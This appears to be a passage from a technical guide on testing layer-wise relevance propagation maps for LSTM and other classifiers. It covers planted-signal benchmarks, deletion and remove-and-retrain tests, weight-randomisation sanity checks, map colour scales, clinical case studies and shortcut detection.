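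Human labels make this problem worse. The surname Kolstad occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier has probably learned to associate it with that topic. LRP marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not. Still, the gap between methods on the 188 annotated posts was too large for such cases to explain. For the LSTM, LRP's top word was on the annotator's list 74% of the time, compared with 14% for Gradient×Input.

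### When relevance and behaviour disagree

Poerner and colleagues used the verb test to judge explanation methods, assuming that a successful network uses the subject. Hao instead trusted LRP and used it to find out whether a language model uses the subject. Hao tested an LSTM with two layers of 650 units on sentences built from fixed templates, which made it possible to compare the model's accuracy with its relevance maps for each type of sentence.

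| Example | Correct verb form | Subject has the largest relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The senators *laugh* | 100% | 65% |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers *laughs* | 84% | 32% |
| The customer that hates the dancer *laughs* | 87% | 46% |
| The officers that the parents hate *laugh* | 69% | 16% |
| The farmers smile and *swim* | 99% | 25% |
| The senator knows many different foreign languages and *is* | 81% | 23% |

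Across the ten sentence types, the two percentages had a correlation of 0.65. Hao concludes that the model succeeds largely by identifying the subject. With only ten points, the correlation is loose, and some exceptions are more informative than the trend.

In sentences like "The farmers smile and swim", the model nearly always chose the right form of the second verb, but the subject rarely had the largest relevance. Much of the relevance went to "smile" and "and". According to Hao, the model can copy the number of the first verb because two verbs joined by "and" normally share a subject. That strategy is sound, but a test that accepts only the subject as the right answer would count the map as wrong. Changing "smile" to "smiles" and checking whether the prediction changes would test Hao's explanation without relying on LRP.

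In "The officers that the parents hate laugh", most of the relevance went to the words inside the relative clause, even when the model was right. Hao takes this to mean that the model cannot handle such sentences and does slightly better than guessing because of a spurious cue. The model's low accuracy on these sentences supports the map.

The surprisingly large relevance of "the" is harder to interpret. When the noun after it had large relevance, the relevance of "the" usually had the opposite sign (the correlation was −0.73). Hao suggests that the model uses "the" to reduce the effect of the noun. But LRP-0 and the epsilon rule produce a similar pattern whenever two opposing contributions nearly cancel, because these rules inflate both contributions. Hao's experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

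### Signals planted in time series

A researcher can plant the signal in measurement data. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) extended the team's earlier experiments with blocks of altered values to 70 datasets, each with 50 features and 50 time steps. The researchers varied the size, shape and position of the block and the type of background noise. They tested ten explanation methods on LSTMs, convolutional networks and Transformers that classified more than 95% of cases correctly.

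The ten methods did not include LRP. The most similar method was DeepLIFT, in the general-purpose version from the Captum library. Poerner and colleagues had instead adapted DeepLIFT to treat gates as weights.

Most methods found the right time steps but not the right features within them. If one feature had a high value on the map, nearly all the others at that time step did too. The LSTM's maps were particularly poor. When Ismail and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked inputs with fresh noise, the LSTM's accuracy fell hardly faster than when they replaced random inputs.

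This is a warning against reading single features off an LSTM's map, but it does not settle how well LRP works. The benchmark also cannot fully distinguish bad maps from redundant signals. Ismail and colleagues point out that a network may not need every informative input, so a map can miss part of the block and still be faithful.

One proposed correction can be applied to any explanation method. It masks one time step at a time and measures how much the whole map changes, then does the same for each feature at the time steps that mattered, and multiplies the two results. This improved the maps substantially. The correction could be combined with LRP, but it would be slower than LRP alone, and the resulting values would no longer add up to the classifier's score.

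Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, designed a synthetic dataset with known features and adjustable difficulty. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) describes a dataset modelled on it. Each series combines slow sine waves with two short bursts of faster ones, and the class depends on whether the two fast frequencies add up to more than 60. One burst is almost never enough to determine the class, so an accurate network has to use both, which removes most of the redundancy that a large block allows.

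Under LRP-0 and the epsilon rule, an input of zero gets zero relevance, so a correct map of an oscillating signal will have gaps wherever the signal crosses zero, even in the middle of a burst. Scoring each time step separately would count these gaps as errors. Adding up the absolute relevance over each burst avoids this.

Higgs and colleagues compared three LRP rules on their Lorenz-63 forecasting network, which is not recurrent. They first used the epsilon rule in every layer, then replaced it in the penultimate layer with either the alpha-1-beta-0 rule or the gamma rule. Because the equations of the system are known, they could calculate how strongly each variable really affects the forecast. They multiplied these true gradients by the inputs to get a reference map that does not depend on the network.

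The epsilon and gamma maps matched the sizes in this reference well, with correlations of at least 0.86, but the alpha-1-beta-0 maps matched them less well. The alpha-1-beta-0 maps also correlated at only 0.68 with those of Gradient×Input, compared with 0.95 for the other two rules. This fits the expectation that a rule without counter-evidence distorts a balance of opposing influences. But the reference uses the formula of Gradient×Input, so it favours rules that behave like that method. Higgs and colleagues describe it as a ground truth only for methods of that family.

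The network explained 99.99% of the variance in new data, yet its maps differed most from the reference in the regions where its forecasts were most accurate. Small errors grow slowly in those regions, so a network can get the sensitivities wrong and still forecast well. Even a network with near-perfect accuracy may not compute the answer the way the equations do, so in a synthetic test, part of the mismatch between map and reference may come from the network rather than the map.

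### What passing a test is worth

Arras and colleagues call their arithmetic test "necessary (though not sufficient)". A method that cannot explain an LSTM with one memory cell is a poor candidate for explaining one with hundreds. Even if it passes the test, it may still fail on the larger network, where gates store content and the same cells hold evidence for several classes.

A rule can fail the arithmetic test and still work on another architecture. The proportional and equal-halves rules fail at arithmetic, yet in the Moneybag experiment they detected the bag while signal-take-all missed it. The two experiments used different memory cells, and the gates played different roles. A good result therefore supports a rule only for the type of network and task tested.

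The most convincing test for a clinical classifier closely resembles the original task. An analyst could take real patient records, raise the heart rate by one standard deviation for three hours in a random half of them, and retrain the same architecture to detect the change. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a Python package for evaluating attribution methods on time series with synthetic ground truth, may save some of the programming. At least one test should include an early event that changes the meaning of a later one, because signal-take-all is weakest in that case. The analyst can also remove the planted signal after training and check that the prediction changes. If it does not, the network may be using something else.

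If LRP recovers the planted signals, the analyst has good reason to trust the code and the choice of rules for signals of that kind. But the network in use has different weights from the retrained one and may combine evidence in ways that none of the tests included. The analyst therefore needs to check its maps on that network too.

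## Testing a map by deleting inputs and by randomising weights

Nobody knows in advance which readings a classifier trained on real records will rely on, so its maps need tests that don't require a known correct map. The deletion test removes the inputs that a map ranks highest and measures how much the predictions worsen. The weight randomisation test randomises the network's weights and checks whether the map changes.

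### The deletion test

The test needs a trained classifier and a set of cases whose true classes are known:

1. Compute a map for each case and rank the inputs by relevance.
2. Remove the highest-ranked input, run the classifier again and record its accuracy. Then remove the top two, the top three and so on.
3. Repeat the removals with inputs picked at random.
4. Compare the two falls in accuracy. If the map found inputs that the classifier depends on, accuracy falls faster than under random removal.

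The deletion test also works in reverse. In cases the classifier got wrong, deleting the inputs that count most against the true class should raise accuracy.

In their 2019 method comparison, Arras and colleagues ran both versions on the film-review LSTM, removing one, two or three words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. They ranked the words once, by relevance for the true class in the full sentence, then deleted words and joined up the rest. Setting the words to zero instead gave similar results. Accuracy started at 100% in the first version, which used correctly classified sentences, and at 0% in the reverse version, which used misclassified ones.

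They rescaled the average change in accuracy so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion, which ranks inputs by the change in probability, scores 100. Suppose random removal lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, occlusion by 40 and some other method by 29. That method would score (29 − 8)/(40 − 8), or about 66%.

| Method | Removing words for the true class | Removing words against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
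| Occlusion, by probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, by score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal halves | −3 | 3 |
| LRP, absolute-value | −1 | −1 |

Signal-take-all did about as well as score-based occlusion in both columns, with a fraction of the computation. The equal-halves and absolute-value rules did no better than chance. In their chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues removed up to five words, and the three LRP rules other than signal-take-all again performed almost the same as random removal.

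Score-based occlusion reached only 50 in the second column, close to LRP's 49, so most of the shortfall probably comes from explaining a single class's score. Starting LRP from a difference between two scores might reduce it. The squared gradient did worse than chance because it is never negative, so its lowest-ranked words are unimportant ones rather than words that count against the class.

### Objections to deletion

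A review with three words missing is unlike the reviews the network was trained on. Arras and colleagues concede that some of their shortened sentences are syntactically broken, a problem that Poerner and colleagues had pointed out. Accuracy may then fall because the network handles broken sentences poorly, rather than because the deleted words were evidence for the class. Random deletion also breaks sentences, but comparing against it controls for only part of this effect, because a map may pick words that the sentence's structure depends on, such as verbs and negations.

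The deletion test also favours methods that resemble it. Occlusion removes a word and records the change, which is almost the test itself, so its high score is expected. Score-based occlusion and contextual decomposition scored 96 and 92 here, but both failed the subtraction task, so a method can score well on deletion and still make serious errors on another problem.

Redundancy causes errors in the other direction. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", removing one may change nothing, even though the network used both. Because the test uses only the ranking, relevances of 5, 1 and 0.1 get the same score as 1.2, 1.1 and 1, so the test can't confirm that a word with twice the relevance contributed twice as much.

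### A deletion test on security classifiers

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six explanation methods on four security classifiers. One of these, VulDeePecker, is recurrent. It reads C and C++ code in snippets of 50 tokens (names, brackets, operators and so on) and predicts whether a snippet contains a vulnerability. Their version had 300 LSTM cells and an accuracy of 90.8%. For LRP they used the epsilon rule with a stabiliser of 0.001 and did not test any alpha-beta rule.

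The most relevant tokens were replaced with zeros, and the remaining score of the original class was tracked. A lower score is better. Each method was also run several times to measure how many of its ten most relevant tokens stayed the same.

| Method | Remaining score (area under the curve) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per snippet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.45 | 0.030 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.574 | 1 | 0.40 |
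| LRP | 0.625 | 1 | 0.029 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.42 | 6.1 |
| Gradient | 0.856 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| SHAP | 0.869 | 0.44 | 5.0 |

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA treat the network as a black box and fit simple models to its predictions for altered copies of the input. LIME makes these copies by setting random inputs to zero, much as the test does. This similarity may have helped LIME come first, but it can't fully explain the result, because SHAP makes its copies in the same way and came last.

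LRP ranked third on the recurrent classifier, although Warnecke and colleagues rated it and Integrated Gradients best across all four systems and all their criteria. LIME's lead is less useful than it looks because more than half of its top ten tokens changed from one run to the next, while LRP gives the same map every time.

Warnecke and colleagues then read the maps as a security analyst would. Many of the highlighted tokens in VulDeePecker were semicolons, brackets and equals signs, so they suspect that the network had overfitted its training data. They also noticed that cutting snippets to 50 tokens removed code that an analyst would need. The deletion results make overfitting a more credible explanation, because removing the tokens that LRP ranked highest lowered the score.

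### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deal with the problem of unfamiliar inputs by retraining. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the highest-ranked inputs from the data, trains a new network on what remains and measures that network's accuracy. Because the new network is trained on data with such gaps, unfamiliarity with them no longer lowers its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each method and level of removal, so comparing four methods at five levels takes 100 training runs.

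Because ROAR retrains the network after deleting inputs, it no longer tests the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that its result reflects which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original network uses. Suppose a hospital's classifier relies on a patient's ventilator settings. A new network trained without them may learn to use blood oxygen instead and do just as well. A map that correctly highlighted the ventilator settings would then score poorly on ROAR.

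*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) lists both deletion scores and ROAR as evidence that a highlighted feature influences the model's prediction. Deletion can provide such evidence about the model in use, but ROAR provides it only about the retrained models.

Redundancy is an even bigger problem here than in the ordinary test, because the new network can learn to use whatever inputs remain. Hooker and colleagues note that if several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy on small photographs held up until 70% of the pixels were removed, when Integrated Gradients or either of two other methods chose which pixels to remove.

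The same work found that smoothing a map could improve its ROAR result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. This bias could easily mislead anyone working with time series. If a map marks scattered minutes of a heart-rate record for removal, a new network can infer the missing values from the readings on either side. A smoother map marks a whole stretch, which leaves no nearby readings to infer the values from, so it scores better even if it represents the original classifier no more accurately.

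The new network can also learn the class from where the gaps are, for example if the readings deleted using the map tend to be early ones for patients who recovered and late ones for those who did not.

Madsen and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking Allegedly Important Tokens and Retraining*, and tried it on LSTM classifiers. Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks some words, retrains the network, and uses the new network to rank the remaining words again. If the first round masks "dull" and the new network relies on "boring" instead, the next round can mask that too. This reduces the redundancy problem, but the test still measures the retrained networks more than the original.

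Anyone training a classifier from scratch could instead blank out random stretches of the records during training, then run the ordinary deletion test on the same network. This trains the network to handle gaps, so it doesn't have to be replaced for the test, although it may reduce its accuracy somewhat. For a classifier already in use, ROAR is rarely worth the computing time.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

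A deletion test can't rule out that a map merely highlights conspicuous inputs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several methods' maps of photographs with the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests a map by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. The weights store what the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes when they are randomised can't be explaining what it learned. The cascading version of the test randomises the last layer first, then further layers down to the input, and compares the new map with the original at every stage. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others.

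Plain gradients passed, while Guided Backpropagation failed. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. After several blocks of layers had been given random weights, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the absolute values stayed correlated with the original. But the signs were scrambled, so the correlation of the signed values dropped to about zero almost at once. These methods multiply by the input, or by its distance from a reference, so the shape of the input appears in the map whatever the weights are. LRP maps have the same property, since LRP-0 gives zero relevance to an input of zero even in a random network, so the comparison should use signed relevance.

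A companion test keeps the training procedure but shuffles the labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared their maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses instead of the real ones, the map does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

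### How the alpha-beta rules fared

Sixt and colleagues ran the cascading test on VGG-16 with a wider range of methods. They compared maps using structural similarity, an image-comparison score that is 1 for identical pictures. The score for alpha-1-beta-0 maps stayed close to 1 even after they randomised some convolutional layers, while LRP-0 maps changed. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of an entire alpha-1-beta-0 map, so they counted an inverted map as unchanged. Both results fit their proof that the rule's matrices converge to rank one, because the last layer can then only rescale the map or reverse its sign.

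Raising beta offered only a partial escape. Even alpha-5-beta-4, which had held up better on VGG-16, converged to a considerable degree on ResNet-50.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to invent LRP, replied in its defence in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first showed that the two kinds of test gave conflicting results. When they replaced the 30 most relevant patches of each picture with blurred copies, on three image networks, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient methods, but they did worse than the gradient methods under weight randomisation.

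Their first explanation concerns the similarity score. For two maps $A$ and $B$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A "map" of random numbers therefore gets a nearly perfect result, and a method with noisy maps gets some of the same benefit.

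Their second explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper weights can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive a formula showing that if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it.

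In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations around the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

### Weighing the two sides

Binder and colleagues are right that a map that changes more when the weights are randomised is not necessarily better. They accept the randomisation test as a pass-or-fail check and object only to using it to rank the methods that pass. They also admit that deletion has flaws, because the altered pictures are partly implausible and the results depend on what replaces the deleted inputs.

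Their reply explains why a faithful map should keep part of its structure, but it does not justify alpha-1-beta-0, whose maps barely changed when Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights. The maps also stayed nearly identical when they explained a different class in the trained network. That comparison involves no random weights, so the objections about preserved activations don't apply to it.

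The rule's good deletion scores also have a simple explanation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* proves that in a wide random network with one hidden layer, rules of this kind produce a map that approximates the input. Removing the strongest features of a picture will damage almost any classifier's prediction, whether or not the map reflects how that classifier chooses between classes. Besides random removal, a deletion test therefore needs a baseline that ranks inputs by magnitude alone.

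The result of a weight-randomisation test also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, combined two objects in one picture and trained networks to classify only one of them. Even Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, which can make a map look insensitive to the weights. Records with conflicting evidence are therefore better test cases for a clinical classifier.

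Newer versions of the test try to avoid the problem with noise. *REPEAT* (2024) describes one that measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the network's weights are randomised. A map that starts as pure noise can't become much more complex, so it should no longer get a good result.

### Randomising an LSTM

These experiments used image networks, and an LSTM needs a slightly different procedure. An LSTM uses the same weights at every time step, so we can't randomise the last 20 steps and leave the first 80 unchanged. Randomising all the weights makes the test too easy to pass. Random weights usually put the forget gates near 0.5, which roughly halves the old memory at every step and moves nearly all the relevance to the last few inputs. If the trained network retained information for 100 steps, the maps before and after randomisation will look very different for that reason alone.

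Randomising only the output weights is a more demanding test. The gates and memory stay the same, so any change in the map must come from the weights that define the classes. The signed map should change clearly under the epsilon rule. If alpha-1-beta-0 has converged, the early part of its map will change only in scale or sign.

It also helps to randomise the other weight matrices one at a time, because an average over the layers can hide one that behaves differently. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) gives an example from an image network, using a method other than LRP. Shuffling the weights of a single layer left a correlation of about 0.1 between the old and new maps for three layers, but 0.92 for the fourth.

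Few published examples use time series. *LightX3ECG* (2022) randomised the final layer of a classifier for heart traces and compared the maps of 100 recordings before and after. The average rank correlations were between 0.10 and 0.18, but the paper tested SHAP and a variant of Grad-CAM (which maps the activations of a convolutional layer), not LRP.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a complementary test that shifts the inputs and adjusts the network to keep its predictions the same. The relevance map should also stay the same, but LRP-0 fails this test. Suppose a heart rate of 80 with a weight of 0.1 contributes 8 to a neuron. If the hospital records the difference from 70 instead, the input is 10, its contribution is 1, and the bias rises by 7 to compensate. The prediction is the same, but the heart rate loses most of its relevance. The analyst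 should therefore choose deliberately which input value counts as zero and report that choice with the map.

### A testing sequence

The checks below start with those that take the least work. A failure at any step is a reason to fix the code or change the rule before going on.

1. Check that the relevances add up to the score, counting the biases, and that the same code recovers a signal planted in similar data.
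2. Compute maps for the predicted class and its closest rival, and compare the early and late parts separately. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, uses a randomly chosen class for the same purpose, but a close rival is a better match for the question a clinician is likely to ask.
3. Randomise the output weights, then the other matrices one at a time. Use the rank correlation of signed relevance, leaving out inputs that are zero. A value near 1 needs an explanation, but a value of 0.1 is no better than 0.3.
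4. Add a tiny amount of noise to the inputs of the trained network. The map should hardly change. This catches noisy maps, which pass step 3 easily.
5. Run the deletion test on a few hundred records. Compare the map with random removal, with a ranking by input size and with simply removing the most recent readings. The last baseline matters because many LSTM maps lean toward the end of the sequence.
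6. Repeat step 5 with a different replacement, such as the patient's own average instead of a straight line between neighbouring readings, and remove whole stretches as well as single readings. If the map beats the baselines with only one kind of replacement, the result may be an artefact of that choice.
7. Write down the rule, the starting score, the replacements and the results, including the failures. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, asks developers to document such a check and to justify its design and test data for the application at hand.

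## Reading one map and summarising many

A relevance map can pass all these tests and still mislead its reader. The published cases show how this happens and how much an extra check can help.

### What the signs mean

The sign of a relevance score depends on the target class, the class whose score LRP distributes over the inputs, so readers can't interpret a heatmap without knowing that class. In the film-review maps by Arras and colleagues, red marks positive relevance and blue marks negative. The word "fails" is blue in a map for "very positive" and would presumably be red in a map for "very negative".

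The sign also depends on the rest of the sentence. In the 2017 maps for "very negative", "not" was blue before "horrible", where it counted against that class, but red before "good", where it counted toward it. The relevance therefore describes the word's role in one sentence, and a single map can't show how the network treats "not" in general.

To find more general patterns, Arras and colleagues built short phrases in 2019 and averaged the relevances, using the predicted class as the target:

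| Type of phrase | Predicted class | Average relevance of each word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not good | negative | +2.5, −1.4 |
| very good | very positive | +1.1, +4.5 |
| very bad | very negative | +0.8, +4.3 |
| not very good | negative | +2.74, −0.34, −2.00 |

In the first row, "good" still counts against the negative class, but the negation outweighs it. In the second and third rows, "very" supports the same class as the word it amplifies, but has a much smaller share of the relevance.

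These averages, including the +2.5, cover only phrases that the LSTM handled as intended, so they don't measure how often negation succeeds. "Not" and "good" stand for groups of similar words. Arras and colleagues first combined eight negations with 50 positive words, and the LSTM classified 60% of the phrases as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. They then kept the five negations that worked most reliably ("neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor"), which didn't include "not" itself, and averaged over the 213 phrases with these negations that the LSTM classified as negative.

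### Checking a reading by editing the sentence

For the misclassified "it never fails to engage us", Arras and colleagues checked their reading of the map, that the network had ignored "never", by writing shorter versions:

| Sentence | Predicted class |
| --- | --- |
| it never fails to engage us | very negative |
| engages us | positive |
| never engages us | negative |
| fails to engage us | very negative |

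The last row is the most useful because it shows that the prediction is still very negative without "it never", so "never" did not change the class. The third row shows that the network can use "never" in other contexts. Together, the edits support the reading better than the map could alone.

The relevance maps don't show why "never" had no effect. Arras and colleagues attributed this to the strong sentiment of "fails", but their own phrases suggest a broader problem. When they put negations before negative words, the LSTM classified only 1% of the phrases as neutral and the rest as negative or very negative. It seems to have learned to negate positive words but not negative ones. If so, a milder word than "fails" would have caused the same mistake.

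A second example shows why one edit may not be enough. The LSTM classified "a must-see film" as very positive. Adding "neither" at the start changed the prediction, but adding "never" did not. Someone who tried only one of these words could have concluded that the network handles negation here or that it doesn't, depending on the word.

### Colour scales

In the 2017 heatmaps, the strongest colour in each sentence marks the largest absolute relevance in that sentence. Every sentence therefore has at least one fully coloured word, even if no word in it contributed much to the score.

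Other scales distort the balance between positive and negative evidence. *XNAP* (Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues, 2020) used a bidirectional LSTM to predict the next step in a business process, such as handling a loan application. For display, it rescaled positive relevances to between 0.5 and 1 and negative ones to between 0 and 0.5. If positive and negative relevances are each scaled by their own largest magnitude, trivial counter-evidence can look as strong as the main reason for the prediction.

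Here are two invented maps with three inputs each, where 1 and −1 stand for the strongest red and blue:

| | Map A | Map B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 4.0, 1.0, −0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 |
| Scaled to each map's maximum | 1, 0.25, −0.05 | 1, 0.5, −1 |
| Each sign scaled separately | 1, 0.25, −1 | 1, 0.5, −1 |
| One scale for both maps | 1, 0.25, −0.05 | 0.05, 0.025, −0.05 |

Map B looks more dramatic than map A under the first scale and nearly the same under the second. Only the common scale shows that map B contains very little evidence of any kind.

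Raw relevances are also hard to compare between inputs, because each map distributes a different score. A reading with a relevance of 2 may decide the outcome for a patient whose two class scores are nearly equal, but make no difference when the scores are far apart. Dividing every relevance by the score turns it into a share, but the shares become huge when the score is close to zero. It is safer to print the scores of the predicted class and the next-highest class beside each map, and to use one colour scale for maps shown side by side.

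### Adding up maps in a therapy study

Yang and colleagues combined maps from many patients. They trained a model on data from 1,048 patients and tested it on 150, all with a type of metastatic breast cancer for which physicians often disagree about whether to prescribe antihormone therapy or chemotherapy. An LSTM processed an average of three clinical events per patient, while a feed-forward branch processed 199 fixed features, such as age group and tumour type. The combined model predicted the actual treatment with an accuracy of 0.762. A clinician who reviewed 69 of the test cases agreed with the actual treatment in 75.4% of them, compared with 81.2% for the model.

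They added up the relevance of each type of event for each treatment:

| Kind of event | Total for chemotherapy | Total for antihormone therapy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metastasis | +3.657 | −1.192 |
| Local recurrence | +0.772 | −0.193 |
| Clinic visit | +0.676 | −0.058 |
| Radiotherapy | −0.398 | +1.064 |
| Surgery | −0.883 | +0.697 |
| Medication | −1.137 | +2.023 |

Metastasis counted toward chemotherapy and against antihormone therapy, as clinical guidelines would suggest. But the two columns describe different patients, because the maps cover only correctly predicted treatments. Each sum also depends on both how often an event occurred and how much relevance it received, so the sum of 3.657 could come from a few patients with large relevances or from many with small ones. The table doesn't include the number of events.

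A different summary of the same maps can seem to contradict this one. Yang and colleagues also counted how often each feature was among those relevant for a treatment. For chemotherapy, the most frequent event feature was medication following surgery, with 15 cases, yet medication events as a whole had a summed relevance of −1.137. Both results can be correct because positive and negative relevance cancel in the sum, and the count ignores the size of the relevance and any evidence against the treatment.

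The event table also leaves out the fixed features, which dominated both individual cases in the study. For the patient with a predicted probability of 0.754 for antihormone therapy, an earlier bone metastasis received a relevance score of 0.728, while no feature in the event sequence received more than 0.061. A reader who sees only the event table could easily overestimate the LSTM's role.

### Inputs on different scales

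Yang and colleagues found the maps much less explainable when the inputs mixed numerical and binary features, even after they normalised the numerical ones. They therefore divided age into three groups and split three laboratory measurements at clinical thresholds.

They did not measure the improvement, but it likely occurs because inputs of zero get no relevance. Binary features are often 0, while a numerical feature such as age almost never is, so it can receive relevance for every patient. This gives the numerical feature an advantage unrelated to its importance in a ranking over many patients.

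A related problem is that if a model codes liver metastasis as 1 and no liver metastasis as 0, the absence can never receive relevance, even if it makes the prediction more favourable. Yang and colleagues had separate features for some absences, and these did appear in their results. One of them, "No neoadjuvant therapy as first treatment", was the most frequent fixed feature for antihormone therapy. Which findings can appear in a map therefore depends partly on how the analyst coded the data.

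### Why agreement with guidelines proves little

Yang and colleagues concluded that the relevant features largely agreed with clinical knowledge and guidelines. This agreement is weak evidence about what the model relies on. The model learned from physicians' decisions, which guidelines influence, so the features that guidelines mention will be associated with the treatments in the data. A map could highlight those features even if the model relied mostly on something else correlated with them.

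It is also easy to find a clinical explanation for a feature afterwards, and agreement with clinical knowledge is weak evidence if the opposite finding would also have counted as agreement. For example, the second most frequent event feature for chemotherapy was complete remission of a metastasis. Yang and colleagues interpreted it as a hint of progressing cancer, although remission means that the metastasis had disappeared.

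Their earlier test with handwritten digits is evidence that the code works, but they did not alter any patient's record to test their clinical interpretations of the maps. A simple first test would have been to delete the metastasis events and record the change in the predicted probability.

### Two recurrent classifiers from 2025

In *FIR-LSTM*, Song, Patel and colleagues (2025) ran such a check, and the result raises doubts about their relevance map. They trained a multilayer LSTM to predict withdrawal symptoms in children in intensive care whose sedatives or opioids were being reduced. The model used 66 features from each of six four-hour windows and reached an AUC of 0.83. In the combined LRP results, temperature and heart rate ranked highest, while earlier withdrawal episodes had only moderate relevance.

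They then shuffled the values of three features among the records, one feature at a time:

| Shuffled feature | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.83 |
| Duration of midazolam, a sedative | 0.81 |
| Number of earlier time windows | 0.77 |
| Earlier withdrawal episodes | 0.57 |

Without correct information about earlier withdrawal, the model did little better than chance. Song and colleagues take this to confirm the LRP results, but a feature with such a large effect should arguably have ranked near the top. They wanted to shuffle features that change in only one direction over time, so they left out temperature and heart rate, which ranked highest.

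One possible reason for the mismatch is that a feature with a value of 0 gets no relevance, even if it is the main reason for a low predicted risk. A child with no earlier withdrawal probably has a value of 0 for that feature, while temperature is nearly always above 0.

The propagation rules may also be at fault. The paper's formulas multiply the relevance passing from the hidden state to the memory by the output gate and the slope of tanh. With a gate of 0.5 and a cell state of 1, only 21% of the relevance reaches the memory. The input gate then reduces the new content's share further. These formulas do not conserve relevance, although Song and colleagues state that their method does.

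In *Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Navakauskas and Dumpis (2025) used LRP to compare an LSTM, a GRU and a simpler network without recurrence. The networks used the six channels of a phone's motion sensors to distinguish sit-ups, walking and climbing stairs. The LSTM was the most accurate, at 98.76%. In the GRU, one gyroscope channel received nearly half of the relevance.

To combine the maps, they took absolute values, scaled each map to a total of 1 and averaged the maps of correctly classified cases. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative relevance from cancelling, but it also removes the sign, so a channel that gave strong evidence against the correct activity would look as useful as one that gave strong evidence for it. They report no test of removing a channel, so the ranking is not yet a reliable guide to which sensors a device could do without.

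The results are also limited because the study standardised the data separately for each activity. This requires knowing the activity in advance, so the maps explain networks whose inputs could not be prepared the same way in real use. The study also trained each configuration 100 times but explained only the best network of each type. Computing maps for all 100 would show whether the favoured channel is typical of GRUs or an accident of one training run.

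### Finding shortcuts

The best-known success of LRP in checking a model involved a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model, rather than a recurrent network. The classifier recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that for some pictures, most of the relevance fell on the lower left corner instead of the horse. That corner contained a source tag with copyright information, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

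Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the classifier's response. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These interventions established that the tag influenced the classifier, which the map alone had only suggested. Removing the tag hardly changed the response of a neural network trained for the same task. This fits the network's maps, in which the horse and rider had the most relevance.

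Somebody had to look at the right pictures to notice the tag. To search a whole dataset, the same team developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* describes four steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every case of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which makes them faster and easier to compare.
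3. Group them by spectral clustering, a method that finds groups from the similarities between pairs of maps.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge how many clearly separate groups there are, and inspect examples from each.

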